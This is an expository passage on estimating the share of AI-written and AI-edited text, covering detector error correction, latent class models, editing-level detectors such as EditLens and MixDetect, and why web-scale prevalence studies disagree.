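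Errors that cancel in a total still matter for decisions about individuals. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor who wants to test patients for bacterial infection, which about 10% of them have. One published study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic and found 97% sensitivity and specificity. At those rates, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. Another study, in the general population, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which reduces the chance to 50%. A platform that suspends accounts because a detector flagged them may similarly overestimate the chance that a flag is correct if the developers tested the detector only on clear cases.

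The accuracy of real medical tests can also vary with the group tested. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or specificity. They also cite a study of exercise tests for coronary artery disease. Among patients with systolic blood pressure of 141 or more, a positive result was 3.8 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Among patients with lower blood pressure, it was 17 times as common.

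*Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* (Mulherin and Miller, 2002) recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for different groups of patients. The equivalent for hybrid accounts is to report how often a detector flags accounts at each of several levels of AI share. This would measure the response curve directly, but it requires enough accounts at each level. Mulherin and Miller likewise name sample size as the main limit on their approach.

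The problem also affects comparisons between groups. Flegal, Keyl and Nieto showed a version of it in *Differential misclassification arising from nondifferential errors in exposure measurement* (1991). When researchers divide a continuous exposure into two categories, measurement errors unrelated to disease can still produce different misclassification rates for sick and healthy people. Suppose one online community has the mix of accounts from the example before the change, and another has the mix from after it. The broad detector behaves identically in both, but the corrected figures are 36% and 49%. The second community seems to have 13 percentage points more AI accounts, although it has the same share of fully AI accounts and more hybrids.

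Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately, with separate error rates where the rates differ. Calibrating separately on purely human and purely AI accounts from each community would not help here, since both communities would get the same error rates.

### Adding a second detector

With a second detector, researchers could try to avoid calibration by using a latent class model, which estimates prevalence and error rates together from how often several tests agree, without any cases of known status. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed how to do this with two tests and two populations that differ in prevalence. For each population, researchers observe how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is. The six resulting proportions are enough to solve for six unknowns: two prevalences,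 two sensitivities and two specificities.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that within each class, one test's result gives no information about the other's. Hybrids can break this assumption even if the two detectors share no code or training data, because both are likely to miss accounts with a low AI share more often than accounts with a high one. If g₁ and g₂ are the two response curves, and the detectors err independently at each AI share, then within a class:

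P(both flag) − P(first flags) × P(second flags) = covariance of g₁(A) and g₂(A)

The covariance is zero if at least one detector flags every account in the class at the same rate, and usually positive otherwise. Suppose two narrow detectors examine the original 1,000 accounts, and the AI class includes every account with some AI writing. Each detector flags 38% of that class. If their results were independent, their flags would overlap on 14% of the class, but they overlap on 24% because both detectors nearly always flag the fully AI accounts.

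Adding a second platform with 500 human accounts, 300 hybrids and 200 fully AI accounts shows how this affects the estimate. Solving Hui and Walter's equations with the detectors' expected results gives a prevalence on the first platform of 12% for two narrow detectors and 35% for two broad ones. The estimated error rates look plausible in both cases, with sensitivities of 87% and 89% and specificities of 93% and 95%. The model also fits the data perfectly, but it has as many unknowns as observed proportions, so the fit can't test its assumptions.

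With other populations, it is easier to see that the correction has failed. If the second platform instead has 450 human accounts, 450 hybrids and 100 fully AI accounts, two narrow detectors give an estimated false-alarm rate of −16%, which is impossible.

Two very different detectors are less likely to share errors, but they may measure different things. When a timing detector and a text classifier disagree about someone like Sobieski, the disagreement counts in a latent class model as an error by at least one of them.

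A second detector is more useful for tightening the bounds. If each detector flags hybrids at a rate between its rates for human and fully AI accounts, the fully AI share is at most the lowest corrected figure, and the share with any AI writing is at least the highest. In the original example, one broad and one narrow detector together give an upper bound of 16% for fully AI accounts (the true figure is 10%) and a lower bound of 36% for accounts with any AI writing (the true figure is 40%).

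If researchers have also measured how both detectors respond to hybrids, they can sometimes find the mix itself. In the example, the two flagged shares, minus the 2% false-alarm rate, give:

broad detector: 0.78 × hybrid share + 0.90 × fully AI share = 0.324

narrow detector: 0.18 × hybrid share + 0.90 × fully AI share = 0.144

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that 30% of accounts are hybrid, and 10% are then fully AI. This works because every hybrid in the example has the same AI share. On a real platform, hybrids would have many different AI shares, which would add too many unknowns to solve for with two detectors.

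### Calibrating on a representative sample

An epidemiologist could reply that nothing is wrong with the correction itself. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that carry over to the study population, and rates measured only on purely human and purely AI accounts do not. If researchers fix a threshold and calibrate on a random sample that includes the platform's hybrids, the formula works. For the broad detector's 344 flags, it gives:

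at least some AI writing: (0.344 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.98 − 1) = 40%

only AI writing: (0.344 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.72 − 1) = 10%

Both answers are correct, so the reply works in principle, but the sample is hard to obtain. Researchers would have to draw it from the same platform and period as the main study and keep the hard-to-classify accounts that Chu and colleagues discarded.

Researchers would also need to know whether each account's AI share is above or below the threshold. Reading the posts is not enough, because comments like BeetleB's can look entirely human. Reliable evidence would probably have to come from the owners' drafts and prompts, or from their software's logs. Ransohoff and Feinstein stressed that researchers should establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result. By the same reasoning, whoever determines an account's AI share should not see the detector's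 score first.

Some owners would refuse to hand over these records. Edwards and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem in their HIV example, where 19 of 244 participants refused the rapid test. They gave more weight to tested participants who resembled the refusers in traits such as age and education, and the uncorrected prevalence moved only from 5.3% to 5.4%. This adjustment assumes that the recorded traits capture the relevant differences between the two groups. Owners who hide their AI use may refuse because of their AI share, and the recorded traits may not capture that.

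A sample that met all these conditions could make the detector almost unnecessary. Suppose researchers establish the AI share of each of 400 randomly chosen accounts, use those accounts to measure the broad detector's error rates, and then correct its results for another 1,000. Under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, an estimate that 10% of accounts are fully AI has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points. Simply counting the fully AI accounts among the 400 gives a standard error of 1.5 points.

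The researchers could save money by reusing the error rates later or on another platform, but only if the mix of accounts on each side of the threshold stays similar enough to leave the rates unchanged. To detect a change like the one among the 150 people in the example, they would need a new sample of accounts with known AI shares.

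## Can the AI share of a single text be measured?

An account's AI share depends on its individual posts, so researchers could try to measure it text by text. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 attempt this. They can often distinguish light editing from heavy rewriting using only the finished text, and some estimate which words a model changed. But their scores are not interchangeable, because their developers defined AI involvement differently.

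### One text, several labels

Suppose someone submits a review of ten 20-word sentences. They draft eight of the sentences themselves, then ask a language model to add two sentences of background and polish the two that state their main argument. The model replaces nearly every word in the polished sentences, so it has produced about 40% of the text.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, describe seven definitions of AI-generated text, which they call notions. They found five in earlier research and added the content-based and author-based ones. The table applies each notion to the review. A token is the word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

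| Notion | What counts as AI | Result for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level | The whole text, if the AI share of its tokens reaches a threshold τ | AI if τ is 0.25, human if τ is 0.5 |
| Sentence-level | Each sentence whose AI share reaches τ | The last four sentences are AI |
| Boundary-level | Passages found by allowing a fixed number of switches between human and AI | The last four sentences are AI, if the rule allows one switch |
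| Intent-based | AI sentences that came from a prohibited request | The two background sentences are AI, if the rules allow only polishing |
| Content-based | AI sentences with prohibited content | The two polished sentences are AI, if the rules prohibit AI sentences that contain a key argument |
| Membership-based | Phrases missing from a reference collection of human text | Depends on the collection |
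| Author-based | Phrases missing from the author's other writing | Depends on the author's other writing |

Here, the intent-based rule flags the sentences that the content-based rule does not, and vice versa. Both rules use the same record of who wrote what, so a more accurate record would not resolve the difference.

That record labels each token as human, AI or mixed, where a mixed token might be a person's word that a model corrected. The document-level and sentence-level notions then use a simple ratio:

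AI ratio = tokens labelled AI / all tokens

Mixed tokens count only in the denominator. Under this formula, a text that a model corrected throughout could have an AI ratio of 0.

To obtain such records, Dycke and colleagues built a writing interface that logs every edit, prompt and model response. Users could type, ask a model to continue from a chosen point, or select a passage for it to revise, and they could accept or reject the result. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants wrote one text without AI and three with it, aiming for 350 to 450 words each. Most tasks called for argumentative, creative or explanatory writing. The researchers randomly assigned one of five language models to each AI-assisted text.

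The 99 participants produced 452 texts. The researchers discarded texts with more than 60 characters pasted from outside, and the remaining 362 make up the AITDNA dataset. People wrote 95 of these without AI. On average, a model produced 51% of a text's tokens, and authorship switched about 23 times. By comparison, one synthetic dataset averages fewer than three switches per text, and another averages about 50.

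Dycke and colleagues then tested ten detectors on the same texts under different notions of what counts as AI text. They report F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. Pangram's F1 was 0.93 for documents, 0.85 for sentences and 0.25 for the intent-based rule. GPTZero, another commercial detector, scored 0.91, 0.87 and 0.26. Neither detector has access to the prompts, so neither can distinguish sentences a model polished from sentences it invented.

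The median F1 across detectors also fell, from 0.74 for documents to 0.69 for sentences, but this is weak evidence that sentences are harder to classify. The median false-positive rate was above 99% for both, so most of the detectors flagged almost everything. A detector that flags every case has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of cases labelled AI. The two medians match this formula if 59% of documents and 52% of sentences are labelled AI. The lower F1 for sentences therefore mostly reflects the smaller share labelled AI.

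Some of these detectors still ranked texts usefully. Log Rank, a method based on how predictable each token is to a language model, had an AUC of 0.825 on AITDNA. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI document higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Documents counted as AI if their AI ratio was at least 0.5. Moving this threshold, τ, between 0.1 and 0.5 changed one detector's F1 by 0.07 on AITDNA and by up to 0.8 on another dataset.

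### Scoring the amount of editing

A detector can avoid choosing a threshold in advance by returning a continuous score. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that scores a text from 0 to 1 by how much a model seems to have edited it. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram.

They built EditLens in four steps:

1. They collected human reviews, stories, educational articles and news from before 2022's wave of language models. Three models then produced a fully AI counterpart for each text, as well as edited versions. The editing instructions came from a list of 303, such as "Make this more descriptive", and the researchers reserved some of them for testing.
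2. They measured how far each edit had moved a text from its original. One version of EditLens uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and takes the cosine distance between the original's embedding and the edited text's. Another version compares short phrases and measures how many in the edited text have no close match in the original.
3. They rescaled the result. For the embedding version, a distance of 0.03 or less became 0, a distance of 0.15 or more became 1, and anything in between became (distance − 0.03) / 0.12. A distance of 0.09 therefore became 0.5.
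4. They trained a language model to predict this number from the edited text alone. The best versions estimate the probability that a text belongs in each of four bands of editing, then average the bands using those probabilities.

An EditLens score of 0.5 means that the text resembles training examples whose edits moved them about halfway between the two cut-offs, not that AI wrote half the words. The detector scores a text without comparing it to the original, so the score is a prediction of how much AI editing similar texts have usually had. Two identical texts must therefore get the same score, even if one had far more AI editing.

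To check the distance measure, three people experienced with AI text looked at 100 pairs of edits and chose the one in each pair with more AI editing. With the measure counted as a fourth annotator, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This supports the order of the scores more than their spacing, since nobody judged whether one text had twice as much AI editing as another.

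Thai and colleagues sorted texts into human, AI-edited and fully AI using two cut-offs chosen on a separate validation set. On the test set, the embedding version classified 90.2% of texts correctly, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. They also tested two yes-or-no questions, each with its own cut-off. For whether a model had written or edited any of the text, a score above 0.039 counted as AI. For whether the text was fully AI, the score had to be above 0.960, so a text scoring 0.5 would count as AI in the first test but not in the second.

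The choice of distance measure also determines which edits count. Phrase matching ignores deletions, because the phrases that remain still match the original. If a model cuts a 500-word post to 100 words and changes nothing else, the training target is 0.

Other tests suggest that the score reflects AI style more than the amount of editing. A single AI edit raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered the score of fully AI-generated texts by only 0.05. When human experts edited AI texts, 88.9% of the texts scored lower.

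### Which words did a model change?

A single score cannot distinguish small corrections throughout a text from one heavily rewritten paragraph. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, separate the two with a word-level detector:

**overall editing (S) = scope (Q) × intensity (M)**

Scope is the share of words the editing changed, and intensity is the average amount of change among those words. An overall score of 0.12 can mean that 60% of the words changed with an intensity of 0.2, or that 15% changed with an intensity of 0.8.

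For training, Bao and colleagues aligned each edited text with its original. A word that stayed the same got a score of 0, and an inserted word got 1. A replacement got 1 minus its similarity in context to the word it replaced, so a close synonym scored near 0. Deleted words got no score because they don't appear in the finished text. The detector learned to predict, for each word, the probability of an edit and the intensity of that edit.

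On the EditLens test data, MixDetect ranked edited words above unedited ones with an AUC of 0.885. It estimated how widely a model had edited a text (scope) better than how heavily (intensity). Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the true scope and 0.640 with the true intensity. For the intensity of individual replaced words, the correlation was 0.384.

MixDetect's overall score also agrees closely with the EditLens score, with a rank correlation of 0.913 for a version trained only on human and edited text and 0.939 for a version also trained on fully AI text. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Bao and colleagues trained both versions on the EditLens training data and calculated the correlations on its test data. The two detectors could share errors that come from those texts and editing models, and their scores would still agree.

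Their results differ more when a model edits text that is already AI-generated. The EditLens score barely changed, while MixDetect's rose on average for every combination of model and prompt that Bao and colleagues tried. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is not exact. Bao and colleagues treat the rise as correct because the text has had more AI editing. The rise makes less sense as a measure of AI share, since a fully AI text already has a share of 1.

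In 86 sets of essay drafts, the average MixDetect score was about 0.011 both before and after human revision, but 0.594 for versions that AI had edited, so the score does not simply reflect whether a text was revised. But its word-level scores depend on the surrounding text. When professional writers revised AI passages, the score fell by 0.309 in the parts they changed and by 0.106 in the parts they left alone. The number of high-scoring words is therefore not a direct count of the words a model wrote.

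*Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of identifying which tokens a model wrote when people and models take turns. Its method takes token scores from an existing detector and averages each with its neighbours, giving nearer tokens more weight. Averaging over more neighbours reduces random noise, but near a change of author it mixes in the other author's tokens. The method therefore widens the range separately for each token and stops when a wider average no longer agrees with the narrower ones. In one synthetic test, this raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.85.

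A harder test used CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 stories and essays by 63 people who could accept, reject or revise sentences from GPT-3. The writing interface recorded whether the person or GPT-3 produced each character. The method reached a median AUC of 0.765 per document, compared with 0.703 for the best alternative. A detector trained on labelled synthetic texts scored 0.491, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues also report 94% accuracy, but only for a single abstract in a demonstration.

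An AUC of 0.765 means that the method usually ranks AI tokens above human ones, but counting the AI tokens also requires a cut-off score. Lu and colleagues choose the cut-off that splits a text's tokens into two groups with scores as similar as possible within each group. This rule always produces two groups, so it would label part of a text as AI even if a person wrote all of it. That is reasonable for a document known to have both a human and an AI author, but it would give misleading AI shares on a platform with many fully human posts.

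### Editing leaves different traces from writing

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tested whether light editing moves a human text a small distance towards the style of AI text, which would make the editing easier to measure. The study used about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts from eight language models, covering Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit. Three of the models also edited 1,000 human texts, using 31 prompts at three requested strengths. After setting some aside to train classifiers, the researchers analysed 273,420 edited texts.

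They compared 14 features of style. The clearest signs of fully AI text were high lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) and high entropy (here, how evenly a text uses its different words). On average, AI text scored about two standard deviations above human text on lexical diversity and about one above on entropy. A simple classifier using all 14 features distinguished human from AI text with 91.7% accuracy, although this fell to 79.5% for one model, GPT-OSS 120B.

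For edited texts, Shan and colleagues compared each text with its own original and calculated an effect size:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

AI editing raised lexical diversity slightly (d = +0.24) but lowered entropy (d = −0.28), the opposite of the pattern in fully AI text. The largest effect was a drop in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs (d = −3.10). The effects varied by model, and editing by GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy instead (d = +0.44).

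Edited text may be hard to recognise even with an effect of −3.10, because this version of d compares the average change with how much the change varies from one edit to another, not with the differences between human writers. If editing lowers lexical density by a small and similar amount each time, d is large, but a reader who has never seen the original may not notice anything unusual.

The detection results fit this explanation. If lexical density had bell-shaped distributions of equal width in human and edited texts, with averages 3.10 standard deviations apart, it alone would give an AUC of about 0.99. The classifier using all 14 features reached only 0.80. The table compares this classifier with a version of EditLens built on a small Llama model.

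| Comparison | AUC with 14 style features | AUC with EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human and fully AI | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and fully AI | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

EditLens also detected 91% of AI-edited texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. AI editing therefore leaves evidence in the text, but much of it is not among the features that identify fully AI-written text.

These results probably overstate how well detectors would find light editing. The prompts asked models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of a text, and Shan and colleagues found that the more a text was changed, the easier it was to separate from human ones. BeetleB's grammar corrections would usually change much less. When training EditLens, Thai and colleagues gave the smallest edits a target of 0 because they considered the text still entirely human. EditLens therefore cannot reliably distinguish a person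 who used no AI from one who accepted a few corrections.

### Words, changes and ideas

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has a clear author, so an AI share of words makes sense. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, and the model might choose every word without adding anything to the argument.

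Suppose Ana writes a post in Portuguese about her town's bus service, and a model translates it into English. Ben asks a model for an opinion about the same service and retypes its answer word for word.

| Question | Ana's translated post | Ben's retyped post |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the final words did a model choose? | 100% | 100% |
| How much did the model change the person's wording? | Completely | Ben had no draft to change |
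| How much did it change the person's meaning? | Very little, if the translation is accurate | Ben had no draft to change |
| Who supplied the opinion? | Ana | The model |

The two posts are equivalent by word count. A measure of change in meaning would give Ana's post a low score, but there is no original to compare Ben's with. If the two English texts were identical, any detector that used only the text would score them the same.

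A log of the writing process could also give the wrong result for Ben. If he retyped the answer in an interface like the one behind AITDNA, the log would record human typing, and the filter for pasted text would find nothing. To show the model's contribution, the log would need to include his conversation with it.

Prompts can provide evidence about whose ideas a text contains, which the finished text may not show. Dycke and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the requests behind AI sentences broke their rule allowing only polishing. On a sample of 70 AI sentences, its judgements agreed with those of two human annotators, with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.90. The ten detectors that read only the text scored between 0.25 and 0.57 under the same rule, though their task was harder because they also had to find the AI sentences. The requests would be enough to tell whose ideas are in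 Ana's and Ben's texts, since she asked for a translation and he asked for an opinion.

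## What do large studies of AI-written text count when much of it is mixed?

Most large studies of AI-written text count the texts that a detector places above some level of AI involvement. That level varies by study, and researchers have rarely measured how often their detector flags text that a person and a model produced together. Two studies of English web pages from the summer of 2026 mainly used the same detector, but their estimates of the share of pages with AI text were 10% and 33%.

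### Counting AI pages on the web

The 33% comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Adam Visokay, Soumyakanti Pan and colleagues. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Across all languages, they estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

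Visokay and colleagues define AI-generated text as text "generated with or revised by language models". Each page has a hidden status of 1 (AI) or 0 (human), and pages that a model wrote entirely or revised both get a 1. The definition sets no minimum for revision, so a page with a few grammar corrections like BeetleB's would count as AI. But the main detector, Open Pangram, is a version of EditLens, which its developers trained to score the smallest edits as human.

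Open Pangram scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages with some English. For each kind of page, the model then extends the identity behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to both results at once:

P(results) = prevalence × P(results if AI) + (1 − prevalence) × P(results if human)

The model is Bayesian. It starts from a plausible range for each detector error rate and for prevalence, then revises them together to fit the data, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval for prevalence.

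False alarms are the best-measured part. On the control pages, which date from before 2022 and come from the same archive as the pages under study, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. A newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on the control pages as mistakes.

No comparable archive of known AI pages exists, so sensitivity has to come from four collections of labelled text.

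| Collection | AI texts it contains | Used for Open Pangram's sensitivity? | Used for Binoculars' sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Fully AI-generated, mostly by models from around 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Multilingual benchmark | Fully AI-generated, also from around 2023 | Yes | Yes, for English |
| EditLens | Fully AI-generated and AI-edited | No, because Open Pangram trained on it | Yes |
| AITDNA | Co-written by people and current models | No | No |

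Excluding EditLens means that the main detector's sensitivity is based mostly on fully AI-generated text, while the other detector's sensitivity is still based partly on AI-edited text. Visokay and colleagues had no labelled AI-edited text in languages other than English, so their estimate of 17.0% for pages with no English may include edited pages at a different rate from their estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages.

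### How much does a co-written page count?

The detectors Open Pangram and Binoculars are almost equally sensitive on RAID, at 0.720 and 0.727. On the co-written texts in AITDNA, however, Open Pangram flags 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%.

A simple example shows what this difference can do to a prevalence estimate. Suppose that people wrote 800 of 1,000 English pages, a model wrote 100, and people and models wrote the other 100 together. Using the benchmark sensitivities and each detector's false-alarm rate on old English pages (4.5% and 3.0%), the Rogan-Gladen correction gives:

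Open Pangram: 202 flags, or (0.202 − 0.045) / (0.720 − 0.045) = 23%

Binoculars: 131 flags, or (0.131 − 0.030) / (0.727 − 0.030) = 14%

The true figure is 20% under the study's definition and 10% if only pages written entirely by AI count. Each co-written page counts as 1.33 AI pages in Open Pangram's figure and 0.45 in Binoculars'. Open Pangram's figure exceeds the share of pages with any AI text because the detector flags co-written pages more often than those written entirely by AI.

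Mixing may not explain all of the difference between the benchmarks, because AITDNA uses newer models than most of those in RAID. Binoculars flags fewer than half of the AITDNA texts that are more than three-quarters AI, which suggests that it also detects text from newer models poorly. Open Pangram and Pangram 4 flag at least a quarter of the texts that are less than a quarter AI. These results show roughly how each detector's flag rate changes with the share of AI text, but the texts are essays and scientific writing by recruited participants, and the pattern could differ for web pages.

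Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags in the latest web snapshots. The share is higher on both benchmarks, at about 80% for RAID and about 36% for AITDNA, calculated from the published counts. The difference could come from many lightly edited web pages, text from new models that Binoculars misses, or new kinds of human page that Open Pangram wrongly flags.

Because the model allows only two kinds of page, it accounts for the disagreement mainly by giving Binoculars a very low sensitivity, 4.6% before a later upward adjustment. The estimate then depends mostly on Open Pangram, which the fitted model gives a much higher sensitivity than RAID does. For some English pages, Open Pangram's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 averages 0.97 in the control period, and since specificity cannot exceed 1, its fitted sensitivity must be at least 97%. The model's adjustment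 for later years lowers this to roughly 93%.

If Open Pangram's sensitivity were 93%, its 202 flags in the example would correspond to 18% of pages instead of 23%. The 18% figure would be about right for pages like the AITDNA texts and too low for pages like the RAID texts. Choosing between the two figures requires knowing what shares of AI pages on the web are edited and fully generated, which the study does not estimate. The study could have reported the two categories separately for English pages, where Open Pangram distinguishes them, but each category would have needed its own error rates.

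The credible interval does not cover this uncertainty, or uncertainty about how the detectors' errors changed over time. Visokay and colleagues allow the error rates to shift once, after 2021. Variants that keep this assumption give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, and one with no shift gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let specificity drift gradually, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not distinguish the gradual version from the single shift.

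Visokay and colleagues warn against treating a detector's score, or the categories its thresholds define ("human", "AI-assisted" and "entirely AI"), as facts about who wrote a text. They give the example of a short story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in 2026. The organisers placed the story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

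### Estimating a share without classifying any text

Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026) presents the Alpha estimator, a method that avoids labels for individual texts. Elazar and Antoniak used this estimator.

For peer reviews, Liang and his co-authors began with human reviews from before ChatGPT and reviews that a model had generated. From these they estimated two distributions: P, the probability of seeing a given set of adjectives in a human sentence, and Q, the same for an AI sentence. They then modelled a new collection as a mixture:

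**probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence)**

The mixture weight α is the only unknown. Multiplying the probabilities of all the sentences gives the probability of the whole collection, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the α that makes this product largest.

Large studies can use word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written, without labeling each sentence. A single adjective is weak evidence of who wrote a sentence, since people also wrote "meticulous" before ChatGPT. But the word became 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence in reviews for the 2024 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and such an increase is easy to measure across thousands of sentences. In test collections that mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, the estimated AI share was within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Three detectors that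 classify each text produced nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was.

In those tests, α has a clear meaning, because every sentence came from P or Q. Edited sentences come from neither. Suppose the method uses a single word, which appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of edited ones. With one word, maximum likelihood chooses the α that matches the observed rate:

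α = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the word as the detector. If half the sentences are edited and the rest are human, the word appears in 2% of all sentences, and α is (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%. Each edited sentence therefore counts as a fifth of an AI sentence, and α would be the same if AI wrote one sentence in ten and the rest were human.

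Edited text can fall outside the range between P and Q. In the study by Shan and colleagues, AI editing and full AI generation moved entropy in opposite directions on average. A word that AI writers favour and AI editors tend to delete would give edited sentences a negative weight. When the method combines many words, α becomes a compromise between their different weights. Comparing estimates from different sets of words would help reveal this problem, because the estimates should agree if every sentence came from P or Q. Liang repeats the analysis with adverbs, verbs and nouns and finds the same upward trend, which is weaker evidence than similar levels would be.

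Liang also tested two kinds of mixed text. Proofreading by ChatGPT could not explain the rise in α, and the method remained usable for reviews that a model had expanded from an outline. This suggests that α mostly reflects substantial rewriting and generation, and that light corrections add little to it.

The meaning of α also depends on the unit counted. Liang prefers to apply the method to sentences, because reviewers are unlikely to generate an entire review. If AI wrote a fifth of the sentences in every review, α would be 20%, even though every review contained AI text. Elazar and Antoniak describe α as the estimated ratio of LLM-generated papers, which would be correct only if each paper were written entirely by humans or entirely by AI.

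Their two methods disagree in a way that fits this difference, though there are other possible explanations. For computer science review papers, the corrected α rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025, while the share that Pangram flagged rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. Light AI use spread across many papers could raise α before many individual abstracts crossed Pangram's cut-off. But α can also underestimate AI use when newer models stop overusing the adjectives that defined Q. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, cites this kind of drift as one reason to study preprints using only submission counts.

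### Why do the headline figures differ?

The 10% estimate for English web pages comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which also uses Open Pangram and Common Crawl. Pew sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Its *Weekly Roundup* describes the flagged pages as showing signs of being "written or substantially edited by AI".

Some of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages without this restriction. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the entire range is above 10%.

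How studies treat lightly edited text probably explains some of the remaining difference. Pew Research Center reports that about 1.1% of .com pages from early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, showed significant signs of AI. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and flagged 5.2% of English .com pages from before 2022. Pew therefore seems to have used a stricter cut-off or prepared the text differently. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms, but it also classifies lightly edited pages as human rather than AI.

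Studies of new material find higher AI shares because they leave out older human-written pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* notes that 35% of the pages in Pew's sample dated after ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in mid-2025 among English pages new to the Internet Archive, counting both AI-generated and AI-assisted pages. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that in the marketing firm Graphite's study of new articles, the AI share has stayed near 50% since about January 2025. The AI share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles is stable, as long as new material contains more AI than the existing web.

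Visokay and colleagues also report that Russell and colleagues (2026) audited 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, cite earlier work by Liang and colleagues as showing that language models may have produced 6% to 17% of peer reviews at machine learning conferences. This again presents a share of text as a share of documents. Russo and colleagues (2025), by contrast, classified whole ICLR reviews with GPTZero and subtracted the expected false positives to get a lower bound.

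| Study | What it counts | How mixed text counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | As AI, if generated or revised by a model | 24% (33% for English-only pages) |
| Pew Research Center | English web pages, July 2026 | As AI, if substantially edited | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | As AI, if AI-assisted | 35% |
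| Graphite | New English articles, since January 2025 | As AI, if primarily AI-generated | About 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | As AI, if the detector finds AI use | 9% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram | Abstracts of computer science papers other than reviews, 2025 | As AI, including those labelled "Possibly AI" | 23% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, α | The same kind of papers | As a fraction that depends on its adjectives | 19% |
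| Liang and colleagues | Text of machine learning peer reviews | As a fraction that depends on its adjectives | 6% to 17% |

Graphite's estimate is the highest even though its definition of AI text is among the narrowest, so its choice of material must affect the estimate more than its treatment of mixed text. Comparing Pew with Visokay and colleagues tells us more about the effect of cut-offs, because both used the same archive and detector within about a month of each other.

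### From posts to accounts

Visokay and colleagues exclude most social media, because Common Crawl cannot reach much of it and individual posts are usually too short. They score a page with many comments as a single document, so one result can cover dozens of people. Liang's dissertation includes LinkedIn, but only its job postings.

La Cava and colleagues studied individual comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable a text is to a language model, and labelled a comment as AI only when the estimated probability was at least 99%. They excluded comments under 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million. AI text was rare overall, peaking at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023. They describe the estimate as very conservative, and lowering the threshold to 95% doubled it. Comments lightly edited with AI probably count as human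 under either threshold, though nobody has measured how this detector responds to them on Reddit.

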